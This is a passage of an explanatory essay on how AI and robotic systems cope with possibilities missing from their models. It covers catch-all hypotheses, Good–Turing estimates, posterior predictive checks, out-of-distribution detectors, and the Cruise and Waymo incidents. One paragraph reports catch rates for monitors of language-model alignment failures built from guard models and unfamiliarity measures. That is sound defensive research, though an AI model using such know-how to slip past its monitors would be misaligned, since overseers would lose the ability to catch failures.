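Fritz and Lederman also found a new problem, which arises even if the conditions hold only in real states. Suppose that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of each. In an ordinary state space, "the flight is late" is the same event as "the flight is late, and the airspace is either shut or not shut", because the two are true in exactly the same states. An agent aware of the first is therefore aware of the second and, by the rule for "and", of "shut or not shut".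 That is the same event as the negation of "shut and not shut", so by the rule for "not" the agent is aware of "shut and not shut", and by the rule for "and", of the airspace being shut. The same argument applies to any other event, so an agent aware of anything is aware of everything.

They answer that the rule for "and" fails for some kinds of awareness, such as attention. Someone can attend to the late flight without attending to the airspace. That seems right for people, but a program can store "the flight is late and the airspace is shut" only if it has terms for both. The rule therefore holds for gaps in a program's vocabulary, and the layered model describes those gaps better.

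*On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) gives up necessitation by redefining knowledge as K′(E) = K(E) minus U(E). In practice, this changes only whether the agent knows Ω, the event that is true in every state. The agent no longer knows Ω in any state where it is unaware of something. Rathke argues that any unawareness forces this change, but Watson is a counterexample, since he knows Ω on the quiet night and is unaware of the intruder by Rathke's own definition. The new definition is better treated as a proposal. Its serious drawback is that Watson knows nothing that night, because Ω was the only event he knew under the old definition.

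### "Something else"

A forecaster who attributes every delay to weather or crew shortages could add a third hypothesis, "something else", as a simpler remedy. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony called this a catch-all hypothesis. It is true whenever every other hypothesis on the list is false, so the list always contains a true hypothesis.

To learn from evidence using Bayes' rule, the forecaster needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Under "something else", that probability is an average over all the unlisted causes, weighted by how likely each one is. The forecaster cannot calculate this average because they have no list of those causes.

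Suppose the forecaster starts with 60% for weather, 39% for crew shortages and 1% for something else. One morning every flight out of Toronto is late, while flights everywhere else are on time. The forecaster thinks this pattern has a probability of 0.1% under weather and 0.2% under crew shortages. Its probability under "something else" depends on the unlisted cause. The pattern is very likely if Toronto's airspace is closed, but very unlikely if a booking system that every airport shares has a fault. If the forecaster guesses 50%, the probability of "something else" rises to 78%. If the guess is 0.01%, it falls to 0.07%. With no restriction on the guess, it can end up anywhere from zero to 88%.

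The forecaster's guess about unlisted causes does not affect comparisons between the listed ones. Crew shortages are 1.3 times as likely as weather whatever the guess. A careful forecaster could report that ratio and decline to say how likely either cause is, but a program that has to decide whether to sell a seat needs the probabilities themselves.

A designer can get an answer from the model by assigning a definite prediction to the catch-all category, but that prediction may be wrong. Uber's software, for example, predicted that any object it labelled "other" would stay still.

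### The doorway with a catch-all

Giving the catch-all a definite prediction sometimes works very well. The mapping robot's only options were "wall" and "free", and its probability that a doorway was a wall rose almost to 1. Suppose its designers give 1% of the prior to "some other blocking rate, all rates equally likely" and divide the rest equally between "wall" and "free".

The new hypothesis gives every possible series of scans a definite probability. For a series with *k* blocked scans out of *n*, averaging over all rates from 0 to 100% gives:

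P(series | other rate) = 1 ÷ ((*n* + 1) × the number of ways to choose *k* scans from *n*)

If 60 of 100 scans are blocked, the probability of the data is about 7 × 10^−31 under the catch-all and 0.95^60 × 0.05^40, or about 4 × 10^−54, under "wall". The first is about 1.7 × 10^23 times the second. Even with the catch-all's much smaller prior, the odds in its favour are about 3 × 10^21 to 1.

If six of the first ten scans come back blocked, the catch-all is already nearly twice as probable as "wall". It also works in the most dangerous case, a cell that somebody occupies 30% of the time, which the original robot would have marked as free. After 30 blocked scans in 100, the catch-all is more probable than "free" by about 3 × 10^11 to 1.

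Adding the catch-all does little harm when the cell really is a wall. If 95 of 100 scans come back blocked, the robot still favors "wall" over the catch-all by about 900 to 1. The robot also loses little by not knowing the doorway's rate in advance. A hypothesis that specified 60% exactly would have given the 100 scans only about eight times the probability that the catch-all gave them. After those scans, the robot estimates that the true rate is between roughly 50% and 69%.

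This worked because the designers could describe the missing possibility using the robot's existing terms for "blocked", "clear" and "rate". The robot lacked only a value between 5% and 95%, and every such value implies a definite prediction about scans. The forecaster had no such values to average over for "something else".

Suppose a cell contains a sheet of glass, which the robot's laser usually passes through, so that only 5% of scans come back blocked. These scans look exactly like those from an empty cell, so the robot will favour "free" over the catch-all by about 900 to 1 and may drive into the glass. The catch-all covers every unlisted rate of blocked scans, but glass differs from empty space in something other than that rate. A designer who adds a catch-all should ask which measurements something unlisted would change, and whether the model records them.

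### Counting what has turned up only once

A designer who can't describe the missing possibilities may still be able to estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose a driving company's staff review video of 10,000 encounters between its cars and other things on the road. They sort the encounters into kinds, such as "cyclist overtaking on the right" or "dog on a lead", and find that 40 kinds appeared exactly once.

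The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. Here that is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The statistician I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Of the 10,000 encounters, 40 are of a kind that appears only once. Each of these would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999, so an encounter chosen at random has a 40 in 10,000 chance of being new in this sense. If the next encounter comes from the same mixture, it has about the same chance of being new, which is why the estimate works. It is approximate, because another 10,000 encounters from the same streets might easily have produced 34 such kinds, or 46.

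A related rule, the rule of three, applies to an event that hasn't happened yet. If the event has the same chance *p* in every trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. If no car in the 10,000 encounters met a horse, the company can be fairly confident that horses turn up in fewer than 0.03% of encounters, or about one in 3,300.

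Together, the two rules give a rough idea of how many unseen kinds there are. The unseen kinds make up about 0.4% of encounters in total, but any one of them probably makes up less than 0.03%, or it would have shown up by now. So there must be at least a dozen or so, and there could be thousands.

The rule of three is also useful for checking claims of extreme safety. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) mentions claims that a nuclear reactor will fail once in a million years of operation. The world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by then, and some had had accidents. Even without accidents, that record would have supported an upper bound of only about one failure in 5,000 reactor-years. Supporting a rate of one in a million by experience alone would take three million reactor-years without a failure.

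Both rules assume that each trial is independent and that the chances stay the same. Encounters on a street do not quite meet either condition. A parade produces dozens of odd encounters in an hour, and a company that moves its cars to a snowy city will meet a different mix of situations. The 0.4% also doesn't account for a new product that appears on the streets next year, as rental scooters once did.

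The Good–Turing estimate also depends on who sorts the encounters and how finely. It is 100% if reviewers describe each encounter in so much detail that no two are alike, and close to zero if they use only "vehicle", "person" and "other". The worst source of categories would be the car's own log, which would show few new kinds because the software had no terms for them. People should do the sorting, using more categories than the software has.

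Even a good estimate of how often unseen kinds will appear doesn't measure how much harm they could do. A car that has 1,000 encounters a day would at first meet about four new kinds of thing daily. All four might be things the car can handle by treating them as obstacles, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog, a man in a costume or an odd trailer, or one might be a worker climbing out of a manhole. The estimate is 0.4% in both cases. To judge the danger, somebody has to look at the 40 kinds that appeared once and ask what the car would have done if each had been a little closer or faster.

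### Learning from past surprises

People often remember being surprised before but have no exact count of their encounters. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) ask what someone can properly infer from that memory.

They first prove a negative result about games in which players may be unaware of some of the ways the game could go. Each player reasons in a language that covers only the possibilities that player has thought of, and so can never believe "there is something I am unaware of". The player is aware of everything this language can express, so the statement is false when checked against it. Fritz and Lederman's agent can believe the statement because the model's single state space includes the events that the agent is unaware of.

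Grant and Quiggin therefore turn from deduction to induction. They say that experience supports a statement if the player believes it was true at some time in the past and doesn't believe it was ever false. Suppose the airline's staff had to add a term for volcanic ash three years ago and one for drones last year. Before each addition, "there is something relevant that we have no term for" was true. The staff can't point to a time when it was false, because they would have needed a complete list to know it was false, so experience supports the statement today.

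Other people can provide the same kind of support. The firm's owner knows the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit. If the buyer can miss something, the owner probably can too, so the owner might reasonably wonder why the buyer is so keen to pay $100 a share.

The inference is sensible but gives little guidance on how worried to be. One past surprise is enough to support the statement, and no number of quiet years can count against it, since nobody can ever know it to be false. The airline could make the same statement after one surprise or after 50. The Good–Turing estimate makes better use of the same experience because it falls as new kinds become rarer, but only if somebody has kept count and conditions have stayed much the same.

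Grant and Quiggin recognise that such reasoning, taken to an extreme, "could be paralyzing". They suggest that people may treat their model as complete when the rest of the problem is simple enough. If a player has always noticed every relevant possibility at least *n* moves before it happened, and the game will end within *n* moves, experience suggests that the player has thought of everything that matters. Similarly, if the airline's staff have always heard about the cause of a grounding at least two hours ahead, they could trust their list for a flight that leaves in an hour. Grant and Quiggin don't claim that this prevents surprises, and someone still has to judge whether the problem is simple enough.

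### Unknown errors in physics

Physicists have more evidence of overlooked errors than most people do, because they often measure the same quantity in several ways. If the results disagree by more than their stated errors allow, at least one measurement has a fault that nobody accounted for. Hatfield compares two methods that use such disagreements to estimate how large the unknown errors might be.

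William Press's 1996 method treats each measurement as either good or bad, and estimates the share of good ones along with the quantity being measured. "Bad" is a catch-all for anything that went wrong, but it still has a definite prediction, that the measurement carries no information. The method therefore ignores bad measurements and falls back on the prior. José Luis Bernal and John Peacock's 2018 method instead assumes that every measurement is somewhat off. It allows each result to shift by an unknown amount and each stated error to be too small or too large.

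Hatfield tried both on three problems. The first is how often two colliding photons produce an electron and a positron. The measured rate was 26% below the theoretical prediction at a particle accelerator at Stanford, 20% above it at the Large Hadron Collider, and 11% below it in observations of gamma rays from space. The stated errors are about 10% for the first two measurements and 3% for the third. The second problem is to find a minimum mass for the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, using two kinds of galaxy data. The third is to find how much energy a laser needs to make a fusion reaction ignite, which means giving out more energy than the laser puts in. For this problem, Hatfield used a single illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take one, and a rough record of earlier predictions, two wrong and one right.

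The table gives the range that each method considers 90% likely to contain the true value:

| Quantity | Ordinary Bayesian method | Press | Bernal and Peacock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of photon collisions producing matter (theory = 1) | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.23 to 4.8 | 0.44 to 2.5 |
| Minimum dark matter mass (billions of Suns) | 630 to 4,000 | 160 to 63,000 | 80 to 63,000 |
| Laser energy for ignition (megajoules) | 9 to 12 | 7 to 33 | 4 to 73 |

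In the first row, the ordinary method excludes the theoretical value of 1, so a physicist who trusted it might announce a flaw in a very successful theory. The other two methods include 1 comfortably, which is more sensible given that the three measurements contradict one another.

Hatfield also tested the methods in 100 trials. In each, a computer generated four measurements of a known value and replaced one with a random number. The ordinary method's best estimate was close to the true value in 40% of trials, Bernal and Peacock's in 41% and Press's in 90%. Hatfield acknowledges that Press's method had an advantage because it assumes each measurement is either good or worthless, which was true in this test.

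Nobody has shown that the wider ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. Hatfield says this would be hard to check, because the methods are meant for rare events and a fair test would need a great many cases. The methods also cover only errors in the value of a quantity already in the model, much as the robot's catch-all covered only blocking rates. Hatfield points out that if dark matter doesn't exist, estimates of the mass of its clumps are meaningless, and no range, however wide, would express that.

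In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California achieved ignition with a laser pulse of about 2 megajoules, below all three ranges in the fusion example. The 10-megajoule estimate was only an illustration, but Hatfield describes it as comparable to real estimates from before the facility's breakthrough in 2021. Both methods allowed for that estimate to be badly wrong, but the true value was at the very bottom of what their prior allowed. Hatfield had set the prior's lower limit at 2 megajoules because the facility's laser was about that size and had not yet achieved ignition.

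## Detecting in operation that something is missing

A catch-all hypothesis needs its own prediction, which designers often can't supply. A running system can manage without a catch-all if it not only compares its hypotheses with each other but also checks the data against what the leading hypothesis predicts. This check doesn't require anyone to guess what is missing.

The mapping robot became almost certain that the doorway was a wall after 60 of 100 scans came back blocked. A real wall would average 95 blocked scans, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2, so a count of 60 is 16 standard deviations below that average.

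### Posterior predictive checks

Statisticians call the general form of this test a posterior predictive check, and Gelman and Shalizi recommend it as a normal part of fitting a model. It has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity to check, such as the number of blocked scans.
2. Pick a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, and use it to simulate a data set as large as the real one.
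3. Repeat this thousands of times, recording the quantity each time.
4. Find how often the simulated quantity is as extreme as the real one. If it hardly ever is, raise an alarm.

With nearly all the probability on "wall", only about five of 10,000 simulated counts would fall below 87, and none would be near 60.

Detailed data are always improbable, even when the leading hypothesis is true, so an alarm triggered by low probability alone would always go off. For a real wall, any particular series of 95 blocked and five clear scans has a probability of only about two in a billion. The simulations show what is normal for a wall, so the robot can tell an ordinary series from a strange one.

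The check also helps the flight forecaster, who could not say how likely "something else" was to delay every Toronto flight while flights elsewhere ran on time. The check doesn't need that probability. The forecaster measures the gap in delays between Toronto and everywhere else, then estimates how often weather or crew shortages would produce a gap that large.

### Where to set the alarm

A count of 60 is an easy case. Suppose the building has 10,000 wall cells and 20 cells that each contain a door, which is usually shut and blocks 85% of scans. "Door" is not on the robot's list. The designers must decide how low a count should be before the robot raises an alarm.

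| Alarm if blocked scans number | False alarms among 10,000 walls | Doors missed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 or fewer | 115 | 2 |
| 87 or fewer | 15 | 5 |
| 84 or fewer | fewer than 1 | 11 |

No threshold reduces both errors at once, so the choice depends on what each error costs. If a false alarm costs $10 of somebody's time and a missed door costs $100, the three thresholds cost about $1,350, $640 and $1,140, and the middle one is best. If a missed door costs $10,000 because the map is for an evacuation, the first is best by a wide margin. Scanning each cell more times would reduce both errors, but the robot would take longer to map the building.

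More than four in five alarms are false at the first threshold, and half are false at the middle one. People tend to stop responding to a system whose alarms are usually false.

Robots that check themselves throughout a task have many chances to raise a false alarm. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests a rule that would stop a robot arm when its estimated chance of success falls into the lowest tenth of its usual range. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the estimate dipped just below that level while the arm was gripping the rounded glass. The arm carried on and grasped the bottle but failed to place it securely, a failure the rule would have prevented. The rule would also have stopped another trial during the grasp, though the robot went on to succeed.

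### A truck that looks like a wall

Suppose a truck parks across the building's loading bay and blocks 94% of scans. The robot marks the cell as a wall. If the alarm is set to go off at 87 or fewer blocked scans, the truck has a 0.7% chance of triggering it, compared with 0.15% for a real wall. The alarm will almost certainly miss the truck, and the robot's map will be wrong as soon as the truck drives off.

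The difference between 94% and 95% would show up after several thousand scans, but only if the designers knew the sensor's error rate to well within one percentage point. No amount of data will reveal an omitted factor that has the same effect on the measurements as a listed one, as the sheet of glass did.

A model can also pass a check because the check measures the wrong thing. The improved robot, which learned the doorway's 60% rate but treated each scan as independent of the last, expects about 60 blocked scans in 100. If the scans were independent, the 60 blocked and 40 clear scans would form about 49 unbroken runs, give or take five. When people stop in the doorway to talk, the same scans might form only 13 runs. Checking the number of runs would immediately reveal this dependence between scans, which checking the total would miss.

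Adding more checks is only a partial remedy. Twenty independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, will together raise at least one false alarm in 18% of cases where nothing is wrong. Designers do better to check a few quantities that the system's decisions depend on. For a robot choosing a quiet hour to cross, these would include how the rate varies over the day.

### Robots that lower their confidence in a model of people

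People are hard to model, and a robot moving among them has to judge within seconds whether its model fits. An influential method came from Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot, a small drone, assumes that a person is walking to a known goal and prefers steps that lead there directly:

P(step) = e^(β × Q(step)) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × Q) over every possible step)

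Q measures how good a step is. In their example, it is the negative of the step's length plus the remaining distance to the goal. If β is zero, all steps are equally likely, and if β is large, the person almost always takes the best one. Earlier researchers treated β as a measure of how rational people are, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, which the robot updates by Bayes' rule as the person moves.

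Suppose a person is five metres from the goal and can take a one-metre step in any of eight directions. The robot is choosing between high confidence (β = 10) and low confidence (β = 0.05). A step straight towards the goal favours high confidence by about 7 to 1. A step directly sideways favours low confidence by about 7,800 to 1, because the high-confidence model gives it a probability of less than one in 60,000. The robot therefore loses confidence much faster than it gains it, which is safer than the reverse.

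The full method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts older steps. As confidence falls, the predicted positions spread out. The planner rejects any path with more than a 1% predicted chance of collision, so the robot keeps further away.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the updating method with fixed high and fixed low confidence. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the updating drone usually stayed farther from them than the other two did and reached its destination sooner. On a third route, people walked to two known goals and then to one missing from the model. The three methods kept similar distances, but the updating drone finished several seconds faster.

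With this method, the robot can detect that its model fits badly, but it can't identify the spill. Even when its confidence is low, the robot still makes a specific prediction, which is that people will step in random directions at about their recent speed. If someone suddenly breaks into a run, their movement falls outside that prediction until the robot's estimate of their speed catches up.

### A confident misreading of what people want

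Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to robots that learn what people want. Earlier methods identified which listed aim best explained a person's actions. Their method also checks whether any listed aim explains the actions well.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee to a table. The model had terms for the distance to the table and to a laptop, but none for the distance to the person. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right aim. When they steered it away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in every listed aim.

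Then the researchers changed where the person stood at the start. Some routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This is the same problem as in the parked truck example. More demonstrations helped, because other people chose routes without regard to the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations together.

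The method also gave something like a false alarm. The model included the aim of staying close to the table, but its formula required taking the cup straight down, and people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor fit.

Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut for people who correct the robot arm by pushing it. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed the listed quantities by the same amount and compares it with the actual push. If someone pushes straight down and the cup gets closer to the table, the push was efficient, so table distance is a plausible reason for it. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup gets only a little closer, the person probably wanted something else, and the robot mostly ignores the correction. In a trial with 12 more people, this significantly reduced errors when the model omitted the real aim and did no measurable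 harm when the model included it.

### Faster predictions and measured error bounds

These methods were slow. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) described a faster one in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. It kept the confidence parameter but ran 8,192 simulated walkers in parallel on a graphics processor. It could update predictions about 125 times a second for one person and 11 times a second for five. Their robot moved among people at up to 1.1 metres per second, whereas the 2018 drone's planner allowed 0.25 metres per second in each direction.

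There were still near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attributed to tracking errors and to people moving in ways the model did not match. People often changed course because of the robot, which made them harder to predict. The robot was also too cautious. With several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free floor until the researchers ruled out fast movement by anyone standing still. That made the robot more useful, but it restored an assumption that fails if someone sets off suddenly.

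Other researchers use conformal prediction, which sets a margin around a model's prediction based on how wrong its past predictions were. Suppose engineers collect 999 test cases and find that a person's hand was within 12 centimetres of the predicted position in 990 of them. A sphere with a 12-centimetre radius around the next prediction will then contain the hand with a probability of at least 99%. This holds however poor the model is, because larger errors produce a larger sphere, but it requires the next case to come from the same mixture of situations as the test cases.

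Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, used such spheres for a robot arm that watches a person through cameras. The spheres took up 7.6 times less space than predictions based on an industrial standard, which assumes that a person may move at two metres per second in any direction. With 99.999% confidence, the researchers put the rate of dangerous failures below about one per million hours. This figure applies to a test mixture in which one person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is unlikely to hold in situations unlike the calibration data, so they added a separate monitor for unfamiliar poses and movements.

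A planner can also recalculate its margins while it runs, as *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) does at each step from new sensor readings. But the margins widen only after predictions start to go wrong, as with the fall in the confidence parameter, so the old margin is still in place when the first surprise occurs.

### Why a classifier can be sure that a fox is a dog

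The monitor for unfamiliar poses is one of many methods that try to detect inputs unlike the training data. These methods are needed because a classifier's own confidence is a poor guide. A typical classifier gives each listed class a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total so that they add up to one.

Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs scores a picture of a fox 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is e^4 ÷ (e^4 + 1), or 98%. That figure measures how far "dog" is ahead of "cat", just as the robot's odds measured how far "wall" was ahead of "free". A picture even less like anything in the training set could score 8 and 0, which gives 99.97%.

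A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use the classifier's uncertainty. Others measure how far the network's internal activity for an image is from its activity for the training images. Engineers could also train a detector on examples of unfamiliar things, but Valdenegro-Toro warns that it is likely to fail on the endlessly many kinds that the examples leave out.

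In a small demonstration in his lecture notes, he trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothes. When he compared a random picture of each kind, the network's uncertainty was higher for the clothes 97% of the time. Even so, its uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes and high for some of the digits. This was an easy test because clothes look nothing like digits. Near cases, which resemble the training data, are much harder to detect.

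### What the detectors of 2026 miss

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 detectors on images from a machine that sorts food. Each classifier learned certain foods, such as seven classes of almond product, and then received images of other foods, non-food items such as glass and stones, and unrelated photographs. A miss is an item outside the learned classes that the detector accepts as familiar, which researchers in this field call a "false positive". The table gives the average share of unfamiliar items that three of the detectors missed when the threshold was set to accept 95% or 99% of familiar items.

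| Detector | Other foods, at 95% | Other foods, at 99% | Non-food, at 95% | Non-food, at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM (activity patterns in several layers) | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| KNN (distance to similar training images) | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| MSP (classifier's own confidence) | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

GRAM was the best of the 22. It caught almost all the unrelated photographs, but when sorting almonds at the 95% setting, it missed 58% of cigarette butts and 91% of wood pellets. Krumpl and colleagues argue for the 99% setting because a factory can rarely afford to throw away 5% of its good food. At that setting, even GRAM let through more than a third of the non-food items.

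Mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, provide an even harder test. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found 655 images that were labelled as one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but belong to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, under the label "electric ray". The researchers combined eight image classifiers with 21 detectors. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best combination missed 64% of the 655. One classifier missed 65% even with its best detector, but only 17% of the images in an earlier benchmark called NINCO and 1% of a set of plant photographs. A detection rate measured on one set of unfamiliar images may therefore not hold for another.

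The researchers also tested models that match images to words. Such a model can compare a picture with the 1,000 listed names and with a second list of things that might turn up. When a language model filled the second list with about 20 close relatives of each listed class, the best matching model missed 51% of the unlisted objects, and no practical method did better. The same model missed only 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names of those objects.

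The matching model could tell a Denison barb from an electric ray when it was given both names, so its problem was mostly the omission of names from its vocabulary. Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names only to measure the best possible result, since nobody would have that list in advance. Their comparison did not include the large multimodal models of late 2026, which can name an object without choosing from a list.

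Such detectors can also help monitor language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines a guard model, which is a second model that looks for misbehaviour, with measures of how unfamiliar the text is. One measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. Another is Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a model's internal representation of the text is from those of typical text.

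| Monitor | Failures caught at 0.5% false alarms | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

The unfamiliarity measures help most when the operator can tolerate more false alarms. In a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of which are real failures, the monitor with both measures would catch about 45 of the failures at the 1% setting and raise roughly 10,000 false alarms. All these monitors used the same fairly small model, Gemma 2 9B, so stronger models may do better.

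### Searching for confident errors

Detectors flag unusual inputs, but a classifier can also be confidently wrong about inputs that look ordinary. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues developed an early method of looking for such errors. In their example, the training pictures show black dogs and white or brown cats, so a classifier can learn to go by colour alone. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. They call every confident error an unknown unknown, even when the classifier has a label for the right answer, as it does here. Under the distinctions used for the Tempe crash, mislabelling the white dog is a recognition failure.

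The search needs no access to the classifier's training data or internal workings. It starts with all the cases that the classifier has confidently put in one important class, such as "cat", and groups them by similar features and confidence. A person then checks one case from each group. After that, the program repeatedly picks a group to sample, favouring those where checks have found many errors and those it has sampled too little to judge. It also allows for the errors in a group running out as the person finds them.

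Concentrating checks on the group where errors turn up can find many more errors than checking at random. Suppose 1,000 confident cases include 100 errors, all in one of five equal groups. Checking 200 cases at random would find about 20 errors. Checking 10 cases from each group, then another 150 from the group with the errors, would find about 80.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, product reviews and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, checking up to 20% of the high-confidence cases. On the pictures, it did better than checking cases at random or choosing those least like the training data, even though the second approach needs the training data and theirs doesn't. The search concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and soon moved away from white cats, which were in the training data. For product reviews, a standard rule for choosing between groups did slightly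 better than their own.

They state that the search can succeed only if the errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish those clusters from other cases. White dogs meet both conditions, because colour and shape are visible in every picture. If grounded flights have the same entries as flights that took off, the airline's records fail the second condition, and the search would do no better than checking flights at random.

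## Acting when the model is known to be incomplete

When a check raises an alarm, the system usually has to act before anyone finds out what is missing from its model. Its fallback is what it does when it judges that the model no longer applies. It can stop or ask a person. Its designers can also prepare in advance by keeping it to places where the model holds, or by having it choose actions that have tolerable results under many different models.

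Stopping is the common default. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021), a self-driving car that meets a novel object slows down as soon as possible. This gives people and sensors more time and makes most collisions less severe. But stopping isn't always safe. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture of motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave, made U-turns and drove away. A car that stopped for the strange object ahead would have stayed in the wave's path.

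### What a delay is worth

Suppose a robot can either proceed or wait until the way is clear. Waiting has a loss of 1 and prevents any collision, while a collision has a loss of 10,000. The robot should then proceed only if the chance of an unmodelled collision is below 1 in 10,000.

The driving company estimates that 0.4% of encounters are of a new kind. If one in 100 of those would cause a collision, the chance of a collision from proceeding is 0.004 × 0.01, or 1 in 25,000. The expected loss from proceeding is then 0.4, compared with 1 from waiting, so the robot should proceed. If one in 10 would cause a collision, the chance rises to 1 in 2,500 and the expected loss to 4, so the robot should wait. The two choices have equal expected losses at one in 40.

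The decision therefore depends on what share of new kinds of encounter are dangerous, which nobody has measured. The company could try to measure it with a person on board to take over. By the rule of three, if about 120 new kinds in a row would not have led to a collision without that person, the company could be fairly confident that the share is below one in 40. If new kinds keep making up 0.4% of encounters, that takes 30,000 encounters. If a collision costs 10 million instead of 10,000, the share has to be below one in 40,000, and the same test takes 30 million encounters. Either result is useful only if future new kinds are about as dangerous as past ones.

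A detector can improve the choice by letting the robot treat flagged encounters differently from the rest. Suppose the detector catches half of the new kinds and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar encounters. In 10,000 encounters, it flags 20 of the 40 new kinds and 498 familiar ones.

| Policy over 10,000 encounters | Cost if 1 in 100 new kinds would cause a collision | Cost if 1 in 10 would |
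|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Always wait | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wait only when the detector flags something | 2,518 | 20,518 |

Using the detector is the best policy in the first case. In the second, the 20 new kinds it misses are too dangerous, so the robot does better to wait every time.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A fallback is a rule, so it rests on assumptions too. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an outside investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what followed. The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her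 trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule behind this. After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Engineers call the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

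Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. The public documents don't show whether Cruise's software could represent a trapped person. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. One wheel spun because the woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the software detected that the car was not moving normally. It stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Like a posterior predictive check, this check could detect a problem without having a way to represent what was wrong.

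Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving again. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for such help after a collision, even if it blocks the road. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have led the designers to have the car move instead. If so, they gave too much weight to keeping the road clear in the situation where moving could do the most harm.

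Cruise updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. The company estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fallback for such rare events is hard to test on the road, because a car uses it only after a collision, whereas it uses its rule for green lights many times a day.

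### San Francisco's power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble in the same city by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may go. There were so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road.

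Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data for the state regulator listed 1,593 stoppages, and that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area. Waymo adds in its filing to the regulator that some stoppages had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

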